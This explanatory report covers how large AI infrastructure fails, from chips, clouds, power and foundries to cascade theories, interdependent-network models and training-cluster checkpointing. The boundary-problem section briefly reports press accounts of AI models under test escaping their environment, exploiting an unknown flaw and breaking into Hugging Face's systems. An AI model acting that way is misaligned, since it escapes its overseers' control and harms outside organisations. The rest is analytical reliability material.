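# How large AI infrastructure fails: internal complexity and external shocks

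## What AI infrastructure consists of, and what counts as internal or external

AI infrastructure is the equipment and software that companies need to train and run AI systems. It includes specialised chips, the data centres that house them, the electricity supply, the cloud software that shares machines among customers, and the model services that other businesses build their products on. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimated that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months.

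A fault in one part of this infrastructure can stop many other parts. Some faults begin inside it, with a faulty software update or a worn-out pump. Others begin with a storm, a war or a government's decision to cut off a supply of chips. It matters which kind causes the worst failures because the precautions differ. Testing and simpler designs help prevent failures caused by the complexity of a company's own systems, but they do little against a missile or an embargo. Any answer depends on what the infrastructure consists of and what counts as outside it.

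### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a bank's customer types a question into the chatbot on the bank's website. The program that receives the question is the *application*. It adds the bank's instructions, perhaps fetches some account details, and sends the text over the internet to a company that runs a large AI model. Many companies build applications, since any firm with a competent programmer can make one.

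The *model provider* runs a trained model to compute each reply, which engineers call inference to distinguish it from training. Few companies do this at the largest scale, so a fault at one affects many applications at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five American developers were each using at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.0 million and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 0.6 million. (One H100-equivalent is the rated computing power of a single Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.) These estimates are very uncertain, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. They also leave out Chinese developers.

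As of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave instead of owning the chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Renting makes them depend on the *cloud control plane*, the software that configures the cloud, starts and stops machines, assigns them to customers and keeps track of who may use what. The bank customer's question does not normally pass through it. If the control plane stops, machines that are already running may well keep answering questions, but nobody can start new ones or move work away from those that break.

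Each cloud company runs its own control plane, and three companies take most of the market. According to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), Amazon Web Services had 26% of cloud infrastructure revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft Azure 19% and Google Cloud 16%. AI-specific services make up only about a third of that revenue, so the shares describe cloud computing in general. Newcomers are taking market share from many established providers. SpaceX began selling cloud services in 2026 and already has about 3%.

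The reply comes from an *accelerator cluster*. Accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic that AI models need, and a cluster is a group of them, sometimes many thousands, wired together to work on one job. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though it had not finalised its 2026 ownership data when it made the estimate. About as few companies design the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* attributes the large majority of AI computing capacity to designs from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Nvidia accounted for roughly two thirds of what those five shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a sponsored graphic and so a rough guide at best. Shipments of Google's own chips are growing. Epoch AI estimates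 that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before.

The building that houses the cluster has its own *power and cooling* equipment. Transformers step the incoming voltage down, batteries and generators cover interruptions, and fans, pumps and chillers carry the heat away. Nearly all the electricity a chip consumes becomes heat, so a data centre that loses its cooling has to shut machines down even if it still has power. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of the chips inside it. Many firms make power and cooling equipment, but a cluster sits in one building and depends on what that building's operator has installed.

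The building draws power from the *electricity grid*, the network of power stations and lines that must constantly match supply to demand. A site can usually buy grid power through only one local network, even if many companies generate the electricity. AI's power demand is now large by a grid's standards. OpenAI reported using about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI compares to the consumption of 1.5 million average American homes.

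The last layer is the *factories that made the chips*. Most chip designers own no factory and pay a contract manufacturer, called a foundry, to make their chips. TSMC of Taiwan took a record 72.5% of foundry sales in the second quarter of 2026, and Samsung, in second place, took 5.9%, according to figures from the market research firm TrendForce reported in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These shares cover chips of every kind, including those in phones and televisions. A stoppage at the factories would take longer to affect users than a failure in the other layers. If every foundry stopped tonight, the bank's customer would still get an answer tomorrow. Problems would begin when chips wore out or demand grew and the owners could not buy more.

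Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* that all this is better understood as a network than as a chain with the bank at one end and TSMC at the other. They used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents and, after filtering, mapped 4,520 organisations. The map contains loops because a cloud company may also train models, and a model developer may sell its models through a rival's cloud. SpaceX, for instance, develops its own models and rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, two of its competitors.

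Cen and colleagues also measured how concentrated the network is. They took each company's share of the documented relationships, squared the shares and added them up, which gives the Herfindahl–Hirschman index:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The reciprocal of the HHI is the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. It is about 18 for computing and hardware, out of 740 companies on that part of the map, about 28 out of 1,204 for models, and about 38 out of 559 for data. Hardware is therefore the most concentrated of these by this measure, which is consistent with the market shares. But the measure counts only relationships that have been publicly reported, and it gives a billion-dollar contract no more weight than a small one. The search also started from 36 model developers, so it probably undercounts companies far from them on the map. Cen and colleagues expect that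 weighting by revenue would show more concentration.

### Words for how things fail

A *trigger* is the event that starts a failure, such as a lightning strike on a power line. A *latent condition* is an existing weakness that does no harm until a trigger exposes it. For example, a backup generator's starter battery can be dead for months without anyone noticing until the mains fail.

A *single point of failure* is a part whose loss stops the whole service because nothing can replace it in time, such as the only fibre-optic cable into a building. Whether a part counts depends on how long its users can wait for it to be repaired or replaced. A repair crew can splice a cable within hours, but a new chip factory takes years to build.

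A design is *tightly coupled* when it has so little slack that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. A cooling system with only a few minutes' reserve of cold water is tightly coupled to the chips it serves, because if the pump fails, the chips overheat before a technician can reach it.

Failures that take down many parts at once come in two forms. In a *cascade*, each failed part makes others fail, as when a power line trips, its current shifts to neighbouring lines, and the extra load trips those too. In a *common-cause failure*, several parts fail from a shared cause, without one bringing down the next, as when the same faulty update crashes every server that installs it. The two can look alike, but they need different defences. Cutting the connections between parts can halt a cascade, but it doesn't help servers that have all installed the same faulty update. Staggering the installation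 or running more than one kind of software is better protection against that kind of failure.

A shared cause can make it much more likely that redundant parts fail together. Suppose a data centre has two power feeds, each of which fails on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, both feeds fail together on one day in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). Now suppose both cables enter through the same basement, and a flood there cuts both feeds on one day in 1,000. The building then loses both feeds on about eleven days in 10,000, ten of them because of flooding. Adding a third feed through the same basement would only reduce the total to about ten days in 10,000.

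AI chips are a real example of this exposure. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that about three quarters of Google's computing power runs on chips it designed itself, while the other large cloud owners rely mainly on Nvidia. A serious defect shared by Nvidia's chips could therefore affect several competing clouds at once, and a customer who had paid for two of them in case one failed might lose both.

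### The boundary problem

An *internal failure* is a failure whose trigger arises inside the system, and an *external shock* is a trigger that arises outside it. Both definitions depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. A grid fault is an external shock to the operator of a data centre, but it is internal for anyone studying the grid and the data centre together. More evidence about the fault would not settle which description is right, because the two observers differ only in where they draw the boundary.

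A stranger example comes from July 2026. According to press accounts that Cen and colleagues collected, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, found a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. The break-in was an external attack for Hugging Face but an internal failure for the AI industry as a whole, which includes both companies.

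Owners can also change what counts as internal. xAI installed temporary turbines in Mississippi, and by August 2026 it had agreed with the state's environmental regulator to remove them all by July 2027, according to a news report in the same dataset. A turbine breakdown is an internal failure if the company generates its own electricity, but an external shock if it happens at a distant power station that supplies the site through the grid.

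A claim that most failures are internal, or that most are external, is incomplete unless it specifies the system's boundary. If the system is a single server hall, most of what goes wrong comes from outside. Almost every accident becomes internal if the boundary also includes the grid, the chip foundries and the other clouds, which leaves few external causes except weather, earthquakes and hostile governments.

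Some boundaries are more useful than others. One sensible rule is to count as internal whatever the person asking can change. A data centre operator can buy batteries but cannot redesign the grid, so it makes sense for the operator to treat grid faults as external. A national regulator can set rules for both the grid and the data centre, so it should treat both as internal. The rule needs an exception when two systems affect each other. In the Italian blackout of 2003, the loss of electricity disabled part of the telecommunications network, and the loss of communications then hampered the people trying to control the grid. A boundary between the two networks would have hidden this feedback and made each network's failure look like an external shock.

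### Four questions in place of one

Because of the boundary problem, the question of where a failure came from is better split into four: what triggered the failure, what weakness already existed, how the failure spread, and what limited recovery.

In a hypothetical failure, lightning hits a transmission line, and a data centre switches to its backup generators. One generator fails to start because of a worn part that nobody had tested. The cooling pumps that depend on it stop, the servers shut down to avoid overheating, and their work shifts to a second building, which has too little spare capacity and becomes overloaded. When the power returns, some chips turn out to be damaged, and the manufacturer has a long queue of orders.

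If the boundary is drawn around the operator's own buildings, the trigger, lightning, was external. The weakness, a worn part, was internal. The spread was also internal, because the operator had arranged for the second building to take the load. Recovery was slow partly because of a shortage that the operator did not create. The outage would not have happened that day without both the lightning and the worn part, so neither can be singled out as the cause. The worn part was surely the cheaper of the two to prevent, although that might not be true if the trigger had been an artillery strike.

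### How bad is bad

Failures also vary greatly in size, and an explanation that fits small failures may not fit large ones, so it helps to distinguish four degrees of severity.

A *brief outage* ends within minutes or hours and leaves the equipment intact. In December 2012, a routine update to Google's load-balancing software, which spreads traffic across servers, cut off about 40% of Gmail's service for 18 minutes. In a *regional loss*, a whole group of data centres goes down, while customers elsewhere keep their service. Cloud companies try to prevent this by dividing a region into availability zones, each with one or more data centres and designed to fail independently. Zones protect customers only to the extent that they share no cause of failure.

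A *lasting loss of capacity* means that chips, buildings or supplies are gone and that replacing them takes months or years. How long it takes depends on spare capacity elsewhere in the industry, and chip factories currently have little. The Tribune reports that TSMC's advanced 3- and 5-nanometre lines, which serve AI demand, were fully in use in the second quarter of 2026. If fire destroyed a large cluster, its owner would have to wait for new chips or outbid a customer already waiting.

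The most serious degree is *harm to society at large*, when people lose things they depend on, such as medical care, wages or physical safety. While the other degrees describe the state of the infrastructure, this one depends at least as much on who was using it and what they could fall back on, so a larger technical failure does not necessarily do more harm. An outage of three hours could kill people if hospitals relied on the service and had no other way of working, while a lasting loss of capacity might do little more than delay some companies' next models.

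## Theories of why large connected systems fail

Most faults in large systems cause only brief outages, but a few grow into something much worse. Sociologists, engineers and physicists have tried to explain why, mostly by studying nuclear plants, power grids and idealised networks. Few of them had AI in mind, but their theories matter here because they differ on how much a failure depends on the outside shock and how much on the condition of the system it hits.

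### Normal accidents

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A stuck valve is an ordinary fault, but part of the reactor's core melted because the operators could not work out what was happening inside the reactor in time to act.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow built a general theory on the Three Mile Island accident. He argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that combine tight coupling with *interactive complexity*, which means that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot directly see. In a complex system, small faults will sometimes combine in a way nobody foresaw, and tight coupling lets them do damage before anyone understands what is happening. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers know fairly well how it can fail. A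 university is complex, but people there usually have weeks to sort out a problem. A nuclear plant is both. Perrow called its accidents normal because they follow from its design, not because they happen often.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) summarises why the obvious remedies conflict. Decentralising a system loosens its coupling but makes it more complex, while centralising it makes it simpler but tightens its coupling. For example, if a cloud company runs every region from one control plane, its engineers have a single system to understand, but a fault there can reach every customer. Separate control planes contain the fault, but the engineers then have to keep many systems consistent, and it is hard to list in advance all the ways they could become inconsistent.

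In Perrow's theory, it matters very little what triggers an accident or whether the trigger comes from inside or outside the system. If the valve at Three Mile Island had not stuck, some other small fault would eventually have started a similar accident, so preventing particular triggers only postpones one. Perrow thought society should radically redesign such systems or, where it could not, consider giving them up.

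### Whether good management is enough

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, started from the opposite observation, that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems and almost never have a serious accident. The group studied the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, and called them *high reliability organisations*. Roberts suggested that an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not.

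In these organisations, staff report small errors promptly, and managers treat each one as a possible symptom of a larger problem. In an emergency, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that companies using AI where mistakes could be catastrophic must work the same way, and that the people and the AI system must be judged together as one organisation.

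On this view, serious failures come mainly from lapses in attention. A good organisation notices an outside shock early and absorbs it, much as it would a fault of its own. Even Three Mile Island fits this account to some extent. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes years of minor anomalies at the plant, which staff handled with improvised workarounds that became standard practice. The paper presents this as a complement to Perrow's reading, but it gives management more scope to prevent accidents than Perrow did, since a plant that had investigated its anomalies might have fixed the weaknesses behind them.

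It isn't clear how far the Berkeley findings apply to other industries. An air traffic controller can keep planes on the ground when something looks wrong, which in effect loosens the coupling, and a navy can train for longer without losing customers. A company that rents out computing power by the hour has much less freedom to pause its service and investigate.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who documented false alarms and near-accidents in the American nuclear forces, agreed with Perrow that redundancy, the spare parts and backups engineers usually add to protect a system, can make it less safe. Backups add complexity, which creates new ways to fail. They can also make people careless, because each person assumes somebody else will catch the mistake. And managers may use up the extra safety by running the system faster or closer to its limits.

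Added complexity is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose a data centre has one power feed, which fails on one day in 1,000. The operator adds a second, independent feed and an automatic switch. Both feeds now fail together on only one day in a million. But if the switch itself malfunctions and cuts the power on one day in 500, the data centre loses power about twice as often as it did with one feed. If the switch malfunctions on only one day in 100,000, outages become about 90 times rarer than with one feed. Redundancy can therefore still help under Sagan's argument, but an operator has to know how often the backup equipment itself causes outages.

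### Normal accidents in AI

The legal scholar Maas (2018) argues in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* that many AI applications may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. These applications are complex in Perrow's sense because nobody can fully inspect how a trained model reaches its output or test it in every situation it will meet. This opacity also makes near misses hard to recognise, so operators lose the warnings that high reliability organisations learn from. Many applications are also very tightly coupled. They act faster than a human supervisor can intervene, and the supervisor may have come to trust them too much.

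Maas extends Sagan's point to AI, arguing that monitoring software and automatic cut-offs are additional interacting parts, which can fail silently or react in unexpected ways. Competition increases the risk, because a team working to a deadline has reason to ignore a small anomaly, and a company may hide an incident to keep rivals from learning about its system.

He allows for exceptions. If people act slowly on a program's output, as when a court considers a risk score, they have time to spot errors. Where everyone involved wants safety, as in healthcare, companies may share what they learn. He proposes slowing systems down or loosening their connections, making them easier to interpret, sharing incident reports, and using a variety of designs so that systems don't all fail together.

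Maas argues by analogy. He shows that AI applications have the features Perrow worried about, but he doesn't compare accident rates, and he writes more about AI programs in use than about the buildings, power and cloud software they depend on. However, cloud control software shares several of these features. It is automated, fast and too large for any one engineer to understand.

### What could prove Perrow wrong

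Perrow's claim that accidents are unavoidable in complex, tightly coupled systems is hard to test. An accident in such a system supports the claim, but a long spell without one doesn't seem to count against it, since an accident may still happen later. A plant with a 1% chance of a serious accident each year has a 74% chance of going 30 years without one (0.99^30), so one plant's clean record is weak evidence. If 20 plants thought to have this risk all went 30 years without an accident, that would be strong evidence against the 1% figure, because it would happen by luck only about 0.2% of the time if the figure were right. But "unavoidable" doesn't specify a rate, so even that record wouldn't clearly contradict Perrow's claim.

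Theorists have also differed over which accidents normal accident theory covers. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Perrow concluded that the Bhopal chemical leak, the Challenger space shuttle explosion and the Chernobyl disaster were not normal accidents, because serious management failures had caused them. Maas, however, lists Challenger among the accidents that the theory has helped explain. If people can decide after an accident whether the theory covers it, they can make the theory fit almost any history.

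A fairer test would classify systems before looking at their accidents. People who don't know the accident records would rate systems for complexity and coupling, and researchers would then compare how many serious accidents each system had per year of operation. If the systems rated as complex and tightly coupled did no worse than the others, Perrow would be wrong. It would also count against him if serious accidents in one industry kept getting rarer for decades while its technology grew no simpler. Commercial aviation seems to fit that pattern. Perrow's defenders could reply that aviation has kept more slack than a reactor has, but they would need to specify how much slack is enough before looking at the accidents.

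In a weaker version of the theory, complexity and tight coupling make serious accidents more likely but not certain. This version is much easier to test and nearly as useful to anyone deciding how to build a data centre.

### How one failure becomes many

The simplest mathematical model of a cascade treats failures like generations of a family. Each failure directly causes some number of further failures, each of those causes more, and so on. Mathematicians call this a branching process. The important quantity is λ, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. One initial failure leads on average to λ failures in the next generation, λ² in the one after, and so on, so the expected total, including the first, is

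1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ), as long as λ is below 1.

The total is 2 failures when λ is 0.5, 10 when λ is 0.9, and 100 when λ is 0.99.

The last step, from a λ of 0.9 to 0.99, is worrying because operators might not notice it. Suppose the number of further failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the usual assumption when there are many small, independent chances of something happening. Then 41% of initial failures cause no others when λ is 0.9, and 37% when λ is 0.99. Operators would see almost the same share of isolated failures in both cases, although the average cascade is ten times larger when λ is 0.99.

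When λ reaches 1, each failure causes one more on average. Every cascade still ends, but only the size of the system limits the average cascade size. Cascade sizes follow a power law, so very large cascades are rare, but not nearly as rare as one might expect. In the standard version, a cascade of more than 10,000 failures is only ten times less likely than one of more than 100. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) describes the pattern for λ above 1 as bimodal, because most cascades either die out early or take down a large part of the system. If λ is 1.1 and the number of failures that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, about 82% of initial failures still die out, and the other 18% spread until they run out of components that can fail.

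*Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) extends an earlier model by Dobson and colleagues that shows where λ might come from. In the earlier model, a disturbance adds a load of θ/N to every line in a grid of N power lines, and each line that fails then adds λ/N to every survivor. If the lines' spare capacities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an extra load of λ/N has a λ/N chance of overloading any given line. Since there are N lines, each failure causes about λ more. If every line had half as much spare capacity, twice as many would fail, so λ partly measures how little slack the system has.

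In a large grid, the expected number of failures in this model is θ/(1 − λ). The size of the shock, θ, comes from outside, and the system multiplies it by 1/(1 − λ). If λ is 0.9, doubling θ doubles the expected number of failures, and so does raising λ to 0.95. Because the two factors multiply, the damage can't be divided into, say, 40% from the shock and 60% from the system. One can only ask how much less damage there would have been with a smaller shock or a lower λ.

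The model also shows that studying only part of a connected system can lead to underestimating how far failures will spread. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) extends it to several kinds of component that can make each other fail. Suppose that each failure in a power or communications network causes on average 0.6 more failures in the same network and 0.3 in the other. Someone who studied the power network alone would measure a λ of 0.6 and expect a total of 2.5 failures from one initial failure. The two networks together behave as if λ were 0.9, which raises the expected total to 10.

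The 2014 paper puts λ for real blackouts below 1, so they always die out eventually. Some physicists conjecture that power grids nevertheless drift towards the critical value, though *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* notes that nobody has worked out how. The model also leaves out the layout of the network, the physics of electricity and the operators. In its simple version λ is constant, whereas in a real emergency it might fall as operators cut off part of the network, or rise as the remaining slack runs out.

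### Networks that depend on each other

In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) asked what happens when two networks each need the other to work. Their motivating example was the Italian blackout of 2003, which involved a power grid and a communications network that depended on each other.

In their model, each network consists of many nodes joined at random, with k links per node on average. Every node in network A is paired with one node in network B, and if either fails, so does the other. A node also fails if it loses its connection to its network's main cluster, so a power station that has lost all its lines to the rest of the grid counts as failed even if nothing is wrong with it.

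The cascade starts when some fraction of A's nodes fail at random, and their partners in B fail with them. The losses break A into pieces, and every node outside the largest piece stops working, which brings down more nodes in B. Because B has different links, it breaks up in different places. The nodes cut off from its largest piece fail too, along with partners in A that were still connected. A then fragments further, and the failures pass back and forth until the remaining nodes in A and their partners in B each form a connected cluster, or until no working cluster is left.

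For a single random network, the main cluster survives as long as more than 1/k of the nodes do. This is the branching threshold again: if a fraction p of the nodes survive, someone moving through the network finds about kp working neighbours at each step, and the cluster holds together only if that number is above 1. For two fully interdependent networks, the threshold is about 2.455/k. If k is 4, a single network keeps a main cluster until the initial damage removes 75% of its nodes, while the interdependent pair collapses when the initial damage removes about 39%.

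The collapse is also abrupt. In the pair with k = 4, about 31% of the nodes still work just above the threshold, and none work just below it. In a single network, the main cluster shrinks smoothly to nothing as damage increases.

If 40% of the nodes fail at the start, slightly more than the pair of networks can withstand, Buldyrev and colleagues' equations give a working share of 53% after the first round of fragmentation. A single network with the same initial damage would stop there, but the pair falls to 43%, 39%, 36% and then 34%. The losses keep shrinking until around the eighth round, when they are less than 1.5 percentage points per round and an observer could reasonably conclude that the worst was over. They then start growing again, and the common cluster is gone by about the fifteenth round.

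Hubs protect a single network against random failures, but in this model they become a weakness. A hub with hundreds of links may depend on a node in the other network that has only one, and if that link fails, the hub fails too.

In the model, an external shock always starts the failure by removing nodes at random. The internal connections alone determine whether the same loss leaves half the system working or none of it. If real infrastructure behaved this way, the size of a storm would be a poor predictor of the damage.

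Real networks may not usually collapse this suddenly, because they rarely depend on each other completely. Some power stations can run without instructions, and some communications equipment has batteries. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, let only a fraction of the nodes depend on the other network, and found that weaker dependence made the collapse gradual. In one case, where every node in network B depended on network A, the collapse became gradual once fewer than about 21% of A's nodes depended on B. Weaker dependence may not help networks laid out in space, however. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) modelled two square grids in which nodes connect only to their neighbours, and found that any dependence between the grids made the collapse abrupt. Power lines and cables also mostly connect nearby places, though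 not in a regular grid.

Connecting two networks can also reduce the risk of large failures. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, modelled networks in which each node can hold a limited load. A node that exceeds its limit passes its load to its neighbours, which may then exceed theirs. The researchers simulated two random networks of 2,000 nodes each and varied the share of nodes with a link to the other network. As that share rose from almost nothing to 7.5%, the chance of a cascade covering more than half of one network fell by about 70%, because the other network absorbed some of the load. With more links than that, the risk rose again. In simulations based on two real power grids in the south-eastern United States, which had only eight connections between them, adding connections also made one grid's largest cascades smaller.

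But adding links also made the largest cascades across both networks bigger, mainly because the combined system could carry more load, which could then become part of a cascade. When one network had more capacity than the other, the weaker one did best with links at about 5% of its nodes and the stronger one with links at about 30%, so no single level of linking was best for both.

When a power line fails, its current spreads over parallel paths, so the next line to fail may be hundreds of miles away. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) included this physics in a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid and connected the grid to a communications network that operators could use to reduce load before lines failed. The researchers then knocked out 5% of the nodes. More coupling between the networks made the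 grid more robust, even when power cuts could disable some of the communications equipment. It made the grid less robust only in an extreme version, which the researchers consider unrealistic, where losing communications immediately shut down the power equipment at the same place. When they ran the Polish network through a model like Buldyrev's, any coupling was harmful, because the communications network in that model can fail but can't help the grid.

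The number of connections between two systems matters less than what each connection does, and a diagram could show very different connections with the same line. If two clouds can take over each other's traffic, the link between them resembles the ones Brummitt and colleagues studied, and it can protect both clouds as long as they keep some capacity free. If both clouds rely on the same login service and stop without it, they are much closer to Buldyrev's model.

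### Designed for the expected shock

The models described so far mostly take a system's layout as given, whether it is random or copied from a real power grid. But engineers choose a layout for a purpose, and in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle argue that good design changes how systems fail. They use the example of a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 sites, each of which is empty or holds a tree. When a spark hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. If a forester plants at random, the number of surviving trees peaks when somewhat more than half the sites are planted. Beyond that density, a single fire tends to burn most of the forest. A forester who knows where sparks usually land can plant much more densely and put firebreaks where they would save the most trees. In Carlson and Doyle's simulations, on average more than 90% of the sites in designed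 forests still held trees after a spark.

The design protects the places where sparks are common and leaves large unbroken stands where they are rare. Suppose a row of 100 trees has room for one firebreak, and 90% of sparks land among the first ten trees, with the rest spread evenly over the other 90. The best place for the firebreak is after the tenth tree, which gives an average loss of 18 trees per fire (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90). If the weather changes and 90% of sparks land among the other 90 trees, the average loss rises to 82. A firebreak in the middle of the row would lose 50 trees per fire both before and after the change, so the optimised design is far better in the conditions it was made for but far worse outside them.

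Carlson and Doyle call this *highly optimised tolerance*. Such a system copes very well with the shocks its designers planned for but is extremely sensitive to unplanned shocks and design flaws. For example, a single tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through. Carlson and Doyle give computer networks as a real example, since these can lose a router without much trouble but are very vulnerable to bugs in the software that all the routers run. Designers can protect against surprises by accepting a lower yield, which for AI infrastructure would mean paying for chips and power capacity that stand idle most of the time.

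This theory predicts that the worst failures will come from whatever the designers left out or judged too rare to guard against, whether outside the system, such as a drone attack, or inside it, such as a line of their own code. It also predicts that once operators have learned to handle familiar triggers such as failed disks and lightning strikes, the remaining serious failures will increasingly involve triggers they had never seen.

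Highly optimised tolerance also makes it harder to diagnose a system from its failures, because designed systems produce power laws too, even when the shocks hitting them do not follow one. A power-law distribution of outages, with many small ones and a few enormous ones, may come from a system close to λ = 1 or from a well-designed system that has met something unexpected. Carlson and Doyle suggest checking whether a small rearrangement of the parts drastically changes the system's behaviour. If it does, design is probably responsible for the power law.

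### Telling the two kinds of crisis apart

Didier Sornette, a physicist who also works on financial markets, proposed a more direct test. In *Endogenous versus Exogenous Origins of Crises*, he reviews studies of book sales, internet downloads, social unrest and market crashes, and argues that the way a crisis unfolds over time gives evidence of where it began. An exogenous crisis, which starts with a shock from outside, arrives suddenly and tends to fade relatively quickly. An endogenous crisis, which grows out of the system's own interactions, builds gradually and takes longer to fade. For example, a book that a famous presenter praises on television may jump up the sales list overnight and soon slip back. When readers recommend a book to one another, its sales climb slowly, and they also decline slowly because so many people are talking about the book by the time sales peak.

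Johansen and Sornette, in *Endogenous versus Exogenous Crashes in Financial Markets*, applied the idea to the largest falls in the world's stock market indices. They identified 31 that were too extreme to fit the normal pattern of price movements. They classified 19 as endogenous because a speculative bubble had come before them and 10 as exogenous, and linked the remaining 2 to the long decline of the Japanese market. If they are right, about 60% of these crashes came from inside the market. But the count is only as reliable as their method of recognising a bubble, which looks for a particular accelerating pattern in prices and comes from their own earlier theory.

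The recovery half of the test seems unlikely to work well for infrastructure. A data centre's recovery time depends on repair crews and spare parts, so recovering from an earthquake can take longer than recovering from any internal fault. Some computer overloads also sustain themselves after their trigger is gone, so they would look endogenous even if lightning had triggered them.

The build-up to a failure is more useful. Before an internally generated failure, an investigator might expect to find shrinking spare capacity, more frequent small cascades or more workarounds, and companies could collect data on all of these. But none of these signs would rule out an outside trigger, because a modest external shock can also bring down a system that has been losing slack for months.

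## Why training clusters fail often and usually recover

In a cluster that trains a large AI model, something breaks every few hours, usually part of the cluster's own equipment. Meta has published counts of these breakdowns and the amount of training time lost to them. These figures show how well a complex, tightly coupled system keeps running despite frequent internal failures.

### Why one fault stops thousands of chips

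Training adjusts a model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Many large clusters do this on graphics processing units (GPUs), a common kind of accelerator, eight to a server. Engineers divide the GPUs into groups that each hold a complete copy of the model. In every step, each group processes a different batch of data and calculates a *gradient*, a list of how much to change each parameter to reduce errors on that batch. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same change, which keeps the copies identical.

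*Synchronous training* averages the gradients from every group of GPUs at each step, so losing one group interrupts the whole job, as *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains. A group can contain thousands of GPUs that each do part of the calculation, so a single dead GPU is enough to interrupt the job. A step takes about 20 seconds on Meta's largest clusters, so the healthy GPUs run out of work long before a technician could intervene.

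Larger clusters stop more often. Suppose each server fails r times a day on average, independently of the others. N servers then average Nr failures a day, so the average time between failures is 1/(Nr) days. If each server fails once every 300 days on average, a cluster of 3,000 averages ten failures a day, or one every 2.4 hours.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) checked this rule against 11 months of records from two Meta research clusters. On the larger one, the rule closely matched the results for jobs using 4 to 512 servers. But the failure rate varied from about 2.5 to about 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days. Some of the surges had a shared cause, such as a bug in the GPUs' driver software, so the rule gives a long-run average and is little use for predicting failures in any particular week.

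### From Llama 3 to 100,000 GPUs

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days in which Meta trained a 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every 3.1 hours. If all the GPUs were running throughout, that is about one interruption for every six years of GPU operation. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 30 minutes (3.1 hours × 16,384/100,000).

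Kokolis and colleagues projected that a cluster of 131,072 GPUs would have a failure every 14 minutes. They based this on the 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days they measured on the larger research cluster, which used older A100 GPUs. The Llama 3 job had about 3.8 failures per 1,000 server-days, which would mean a failure every 23 minutes on a cluster of 131,072 GPUs. The smaller research cluster also used A100s but had only 2.34, perhaps because its work put less strain on them. At that rate, the 131,072-GPU cluster would have a failure every 38 minutes.

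### The arithmetic of saving work

Clusters recover using *checkpoints*, saved copies of the parameters and everything else needed to resume training. After a failure, the job reloads the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. Saving checkpoints more often leaves less work to repeat, but each one takes time to save.

Let S be the time needed to save a checkpoint, M the average time between failures and T the interval between checkpoints. Saving takes up a fraction S/T of the time. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval, so repeated work takes up about T/(2M). The total, S/T + T/(2M), is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives the formula that Young published in 1974:

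T = √(2SM)

If saving takes one minute and failures come every 30 minutes, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 30), or about 7.7 minutes. The cluster then spends about 13% of its time saving and another 13% repeating work. If each save paused training for only five seconds, the best interval would be about 2.2 minutes, and the cluster would lose about 7.5% of its time in total.

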